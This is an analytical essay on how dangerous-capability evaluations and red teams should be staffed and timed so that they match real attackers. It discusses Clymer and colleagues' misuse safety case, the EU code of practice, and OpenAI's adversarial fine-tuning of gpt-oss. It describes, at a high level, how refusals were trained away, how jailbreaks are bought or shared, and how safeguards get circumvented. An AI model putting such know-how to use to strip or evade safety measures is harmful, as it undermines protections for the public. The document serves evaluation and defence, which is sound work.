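But the definition is conditional on the model trying, so an evaluator has to decide which instructions, tools and number of attempts count as a proper try. This choice matters because a language model may fail with one set of instructions and succeed with another. A modification budget is one way to decide. It gives the model whatever instructions, tools and attempts a person of skill *s* could arrange in *h* hours at date *t*. The word "reliably" also needs a number, which is *p*.

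Solubility works in a similar way. About 360 grams of table salt will dissolve in a liter of water at room temperature, but less than a gram will dissolve in a liter of pure alcohol. Solubility is still a property of salt, because once chemists specify the solvent and the temperature, the amount that dissolves depends on what salt is like. If someone invented a new solvent, people could do more with salt even though the salt itself hadn't changed.

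Reachable capability can be relative to the attacker's budget and the date without being arbitrary. For a fixed attacker, date and task, two models will get different scores, and the difference is due to the models. The function *R*, which has a value for every budget and date, is a property of the weights and doesn't change. As time passes, real attackers move to a different point on it, which is what "the model has become more dangerous" loosely means.

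The comparison fails in at least two places. Anyone can buy pure alcohol and repeat the measurement, but *t* stands for everything public on a given day, including the agents available to rent. Evaluators can't hire an attacker from 2028, and if a company has withdrawn its old agents, they can't fully re-create an attacker from 2025 either. Some parts of the function therefore can't be measured by experiment.

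The other difficulty is that an attacker may supply the capability instead of finding it in the model. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, so it draws on what the model already has. Heavy fine-tuning is closer to supplying the capability, because it produces a new file with abilities the old one may not have had. With a large enough budget, an attacker could start from random numbers and train a leading model, so every file would have the same reachable capability. A strong agent raises the same problem if it does the task itself and the old model contributes almost nothing.

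Evaluators can correct for this by also measuring what the same attacker would achieve without the model. If a novice with ten hours and a rented agent scores 60% with the model and 55% without it, only five percentage points are due to the model. That difference matters to a developer deciding whether to release the model's weights, though the 60% is still useful for judging how dangerous novices are.

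Any safety claim based on such a measurement should include the measurement's date. "Engineers with 100 hours, using the tools and agents public in December 2026, reached 45%" will remain true, but it doesn't predict what the same budget will achieve in 2027. The developer of a closed model can test again next year and tighten its safeguards if the figure has risen. An open-weight developer can't revise its decision after release, so it has to estimate beforehand what later attackers will be able to do. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that open-weight developers set the capability levels that trigger concern more conservatively than they would for a closed model.

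## What does the staffing of a red team assume about the attacker?

When a developer reports that its red team could not get dangerous performance out of a model, readers tend to conclude that attackers couldn't either. Written out, the reasoning goes:

1. The red team tried to reach a dangerous score and failed.
2. Its members are at least as able as the attacker.
3. They worked for at least as long as the attacker would.
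4. So the attacker would fail too.

The team's failure is documented, but how its ability and time compare with the attacker's depends on which attacker the developer has in mind. Five engineers working for a month easily outmatch a biology graduate with a free weekend, but not an intelligence service.

A red team's failure doesn't quite show that an attacker would fail, even if the team has at least as much expertise and works at least as many hours. The team also has to start with access and tools at least as good as the attacker's, and has to want to succeed. Luck matters too, because a team with a 50% chance of success fails half the time, and an equally able attacker who then works for as long has the same 50% chance.

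### Contractors in place of terrorists

Clymer's post for Redwood Research gives an easy case, comparing a red team of 100 full-time contractors with terrorists acting alone. The team probably has more people than all such terrorists combined, and each member is probably more skilled. It can't match everyone who works on open models, but it can read whatever they publish, just as the terrorists can.

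*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) makes the comparison between red team and attacker an explicit claim. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some limit. In this one, a hypothetical developer argues that a chatbot's safeguards keep novices from using it to cause large-scale harm. The paper defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000, and it counts only attempts that last more than two weeks. The argument depends on the red team's members being more competent than novices on average and having competitive resources and good incentives.

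The proposed evidence for this is mostly about hiring and pay. The developer hires contractors with a record of getting past safeguards, pays them a wage plus a bonus for success, and drops those who do much worse than the rest. Nobody on the team should own shares in the company, since shareholders may gain from a release. The team can use anything a novice could, including other AI models and a cash budget for buying jailbreaks on black markets. A public bounty program adds people with different ideas.

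A count of hours leaves out the red teamers' incentives. If an employee who would rather not delay a launch and a contractor paid to find a jailbreak each work 100 hours, the contractor has probably searched harder.

A comparison of averages also leaves out the number of attackers, since the most dangerous of 1,000 novices is far above the average one. Clymer and colleagues account for the number separately, in a formula for risk:

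Risk = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

Here *a* is the expected number of attempts, *D* is the expected damage from a success, *p*(*t*) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time *t*, and *f*(*t*) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. Suppose there are ten attempts a year. Half last 100 hours and have a 1% chance of success, and half last 1,000 hours and have an 11% chance. The average chance is 6%, so the developer should expect 0.6 successes a year.

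The red team's results enter the formula as a delay. If its members take 60 hours to get past the safeguards, an attacker who would otherwise have needed 100 hours needs 160. The results are therefore useful even if the team gets past the safeguards, but the estimated delay will be too long if its members are slower than the attackers.

Once a model is public, many more people can look for jailbreaks and share them with novices. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the red team to keep working after release, and the developer to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In their example simulation, the risk took three months to exceed the limit after a universal jailbreak became public, which would leave the developer time to react. They acknowledge that the approach doesn't suit harms that take only a few days to carry out.

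### Amateurs and states

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) accept that evaluators could in principle rule out misuse by outperforming attackers, but they doubt that current evaluators manage this. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs, who lack money and expertise, but might not match a state. Evaluators would also struggle to measure that gap, because governments classify information about their own abilities.

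Evaluators can use versions of the model that attackers can't get, such as one without safety training or one fine-tuned for a dangerous task. They lose most of this advantage if somebody steals the weights or the developer publishes them. A red team's result for a closed model may therefore depend on the company's security as well as on the team.

Barnett and Thiergart also give a reason to worry less about states. A government with its own experts may find it easier to use them than to put thousands of hours into a model that is no better than those experts. This reason no longer applies once a model exceeds human abilities or can automate attacks at scale. For hacking, it was already doubtful by August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its most severe cyberattack threshold.

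Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect that a bad actor might work much harder than the red team, so they give the team better access to make up for the difference. They also recommend separating the team from the people who build the safeguards, because the two groups could otherwise share blind spots. Giving the team better access is a sensible correction, but nobody has measured how many hours of an attacker's work it replaces.

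### Do 20 business days match any attacker?

Developers of the most advanced AI models can follow the EU's voluntary code of practice to comply with the AI Act. In that code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires evaluators to at least match the elicitation abilities of the "misuse actors" relevant to each risk. Developers still have to decide which actors are relevant.

Evaluation teams must combine technical expertise with knowledge of the field where the harm would occur. The code lists three indicative qualifications:

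- a PhD, recognized publications, or equivalent research or engineering experience;
- having designed an evaluation method that is published and either peer-reviewed or widely used;
- three years of work in a directly relevant field, or equivalent experience if the field is new.

Like most credentials, these predict performance only loosely, and an excellent evaluator might be a mediocre attacker. The code requires "adequate staffing" but doesn't say how many people that means, and a developer that hires outside evaluators may accept their assurance that they have enough.

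Teams must also have enough time to design, debug, run and analyze their tests. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods, which is 160 hours per person at eight hours a day. RAND's levels convert roughly to 40 hours of work for an amateur, 200 for a lone professional and 8,000 for a crime syndicate. In 20 days, one tester would exceed the amateur's hours and two would exceed the professional's, but matching the syndicate's would take 50 testers.

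Those figures overstate the testers' time, because the 20 days also have to cover building and analyzing the tests. If that takes half the time, each person has only 80 hours left to improve the model's performance. Twenty days is therefore a reasonable match for a lone attacker who gives up within a few weeks, but a poor one for the more patient novices in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who have no time limit. Active Site gave even the inexperienced volunteers in its laboratory trial eight weeks.

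The code allows tests longer than 20 days, and the duty to match relevant attackers applies however long the test lasts. A developer worried about well-staffed attackers would have to add people, add weeks, or show that its own tools make up the difference.

### How long outside testers have had

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, reports that the longest continuous access any outside evaluator had before a model's release was twenty business days, or four weeks.

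| Model | Longest continuous outside access | Compared with four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | More than 2 weeks, at most 3 | Shorter |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | More than 3 weeks, at most 5 | Unclear |
| Grok 4 | More than 5 weeks | Longer |

The figures are for outside testers only, and the companies' own staff may have had longer. The figures also don't always match other accounts. METR reports receiving GPT-5 four weeks before release, which is longer than the table's figure. The difference may be because the access wasn't continuous. METR had an earlier version of GPT-4.5 for only a week before release.

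Without staff numbers, none of these periods can be converted into hours of work. Access also varied. Google's outside testers used Gemini without its safety filters, but through an interface that limited how much they could use it. OpenAI and xAI gave at least some testers a version that had not been trained to refuse. Someone who runs downloaded weights on their own chips can use the model as much as those chips allow.

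By 2026 some testers had better access, though not necessarily more time. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the final version, a "railfree" version, the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up OpenAI's harness. Such a guide can save outsiders days of looking for faults like the two settings that held this model back on the puzzle games.

Outside testers may also get to start earlier. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research objects that until recently outside testers often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before release, and calls for evaluators with the same access as employees. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would let outside groups test models during training, but according to Constantin's *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026), the company named no partner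 and set no terms of access.

Another proposal, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), would ban companies from using a new model internally until they had tested it for a fixed period, starting at 10 calendar days and possibly rising to 90. Ten calendar days include at most eight business days, well under the code's 20, while 90 include about 64. A minimum period doesn't set the amount of labor, so a company could meet it with one tester or fifty.

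### OpenAI plays the attacker

Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, it had to consider attackers with full access to the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI staff fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

The researchers assumed an adversary with technical expertise, knowledge of machine learning, the ability to collect specialist data, and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. The adversary also had strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, even $1 million would buy 400,000 GPU-hours. The adversary could do a lot of further training but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch.

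OpenAI's researchers played this adversary using the company's most effective internal techniques and the same training software it uses for its reasoning models. To remove the model's refusals, they rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

For biology, they trained gpt-oss to search the web and gave it public and private sets of questions. In early experiments, it was furthest behind experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had another model, o3, insert errors into procedures from the internet and trained gpt-oss to find them. They note that assembling some of this material probably takes more expertise than a novice has.

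The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for biological risk. On separate tests by SecureBio, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight model with web access. The fine-tuned model did worse than human experts at finding errors in procedures.

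The model's hacking ability improved much less. After training on 264 exercises, the model did slightly better on professional-level ones, but the difference was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. Other methods, such as having the model choose the best of several next steps, added at most four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

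Many of the failures happened because the model managed its time badly, misused tools or gave up on promising approaches, which had little to do with hacking. Better scaffolding can sometimes fix such faults. The researchers acknowledge that their scaffolding was simple and that they didn't try adding back the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models. The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities of existing open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. They had not fine-tuned the existing models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

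### The missing hours in the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues don't say how many people did the work or how long it took. The paper has five authors, who thank colleagues for help with web training, fine-tuning and designing the hacking tests. The assumed attacker has a computing budget but no stated team size or deadline. Readers therefore can't check whether the team worked at least as long as the attacker it represented.

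That budget exceeds the total that RAND allows a crime syndicate, and would be more typical of an institution that assigns 100 people for a year, or about 200,000 hours. If the five authors had worked full time for two months, they would have put in about 1,700 hours, less than 1% of that.

OpenAI's tools would have made up for some of the difference. Its training software took years of other people's work to build, and most attackers would have to replace it or do without it. The study is therefore good evidence about an outside team with ordinary tools and a few months, but much weaker evidence about a patient team of 100 specialists, which is closer to what the assumed budget could support.

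### METR's review

METR reviewed OpenAI's methods before the release but did not attack the model itself. It worked from an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and records of tests on o4-mini, which OpenAI had fine-tuned first. METR did the review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published account.

OpenAI considered only recommendations that it could carry out in 14 business days, or 112 hours per person, with data it could obtain. A company planning a release has to set some limit, but this one excludes any improvement that would take a month. An attacker who has downloaded the weights can spend that month at any time.

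METR made 17 recommendations and classed six as highly urgent. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted. By METR's count, these included five of the seven about elicitation. For example, METR recommended training on data more like one of the tests of laboratory procedures, and OpenAI added the procedures with deliberate errors. So reviewers who had never worked on the model found ways to make the simulated attack stronger.

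Another urgent recommendation was to clarify the assumptions about low-resource actors' compute, expertise and data. OpenAI responded with its description of the adversary, and METR counted the recommendation as implemented. But that adversary has a seven-figure computing budget, so it is not really a low-resource actor. The result can still apply to poorer attackers if they have no more skill, hours or compute than the test team.

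METR points out that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the assumed adversary. For example, it would be out of scope if a biology startup retrained gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and published the new weights. A novice could then download a model whose capabilities OpenAI's researchers had never tried to match.

### Advantages on each side

A red team and an attacker work under different conditions, so the one with more hours can still achieve less.

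| | Evaluators | Attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Often a version without refusals, and sometimes its private reasoning | The product with its safeguards, or open or stolen weights |
| Tools | Sometimes the developer's training software or setup guides | Whatever they can download, build, buy or steal |
| Feedback | Test questions with known answers | Often only the result of trying something in practice |
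| People | Usually a small team | Possibly thousands, with very different backgrounds |
| Time | Usually a few weeks before release | As long as the model or its weights are available |
| Legal limits | Must obey the law | May use stolen accounts or false identities |

Access can save testers a lot of work. A tester with a version of the model that doesn't refuse skips the hours an attacker would spend on jailbreaks. This advantage is small if the attacker has open weights.

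A red team can allow for the legal limits on its work more easily than it can reproduce the variety of real attackers. Ten engineers from the same company may share the same habits and miss an idea that one of a thousand strangers might find in an afternoon. For the legal limits, Clymer and colleagues suggest that experts estimate how much illegal methods would help an attacker whose account the developer has banned.

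### A hundred attackers with 40 hours each

Suppose a red team works for 3,000 hours without success, and 100 attackers then work for 40 hours each. The team has worked 75 times as long as any one attacker. If the attackers are no more skilled than the team and have no better access, every premise of the stand-in argument is true of each attacker.

The group as a whole may still succeed. As explained earlier, 3,000 unsuccessful hours are consistent with a rate of up to about 0.001 successes an hour. At that rate, one attacker with 40 hours has a 3.9% chance. Together the attackers work 4,000 hours, so the chance of at least one success is

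1 − e^(−0.001 × 100 × 40) = 1 − e^(−4) ≈ 98%

The 98% is an upper limit, because the true rate could be much lower than 0.001. If the rate were a tenth of that, perhaps because the attackers were less skilled than the team, the chance would fall to 33%. The calculation also assumes that the attackers' results are independent. If all 100 follow the same online guide, they will mostly succeed or fail together, and the chance could be close to the 3.9% for one person.

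Clymer's team of 100 contractors would provide much better evidence. If they worked for a year (about 200,000 hours in total) without success, the upper limit for the same attackers would fall to about 6%, because the contractors' hours would greatly exceed the attackers' combined hours. To make this comparison, a developer needs an estimate of how many people might try, which few evaluations provide.

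The chance of at least one success matters most for open-weight models, because the developer can't stop a successful method from spreading. A group of attackers is also more dangerous when the task is to find a single weakness than when it requires months of cumulative work, which attackers with 40 hours each would never finish, however many there were.

### What evaluators should disclose

Developers publish some details of their elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares their reports with the EU code, covering techniques such as flexible token limits and repeated attempts. Readers also need to know who applied the techniques and for how long. The table's middle column gives an invented example of full disclosure, and the last column shows what Wallace and colleagues reported.

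| What to disclose | Invented example | The gpt-oss study |
|---|---|---|
| Hours by skill class | Three engineers, 600 hours in total; two virologists, 200 hours | Not stated |
| Access | Weights of the release version | Weights of a near-final version |
| Inherited tools | Private training software that took 5,000 hours to build | OpenAI's training software and private datasets, with no labor figure |
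| Stopping rule | Stop after 200 hours without a gain of two points | For hacking, scores on a validation set decided when training stopped |
| Date | Public tools and agents as of December 1, 2026 | August 2025 |
| Attacker represented | One engineer and one biologist, working full time for six months | A skilled adversary with a seven-figure computing budget |

The stopping rule matters because a red team's final score is weaker evidence of a limit if the team ran out of time than if it kept working long after the score stopped rising. If a team planned to stop after 200 hours without progress but had to finish early for a launch, it should report both the rule and the early finish.

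Publishing these figures would not help attackers much. Wallace and colleagues withheld their modified weights and only outlined their methods, and a count of hours reveals less than an outline.

Disclosure would also expose mismatches between the red team and the attacker it is meant to represent. In the invented example, the attacker's engineer has about 1,000 hours, but the evaluators' engineers worked only 600. The evaluators might reply that their private software more than made up for the missing 400 hours. Another laboratory could test this claim by giving its own engineers 1,000 hours and only public tools.
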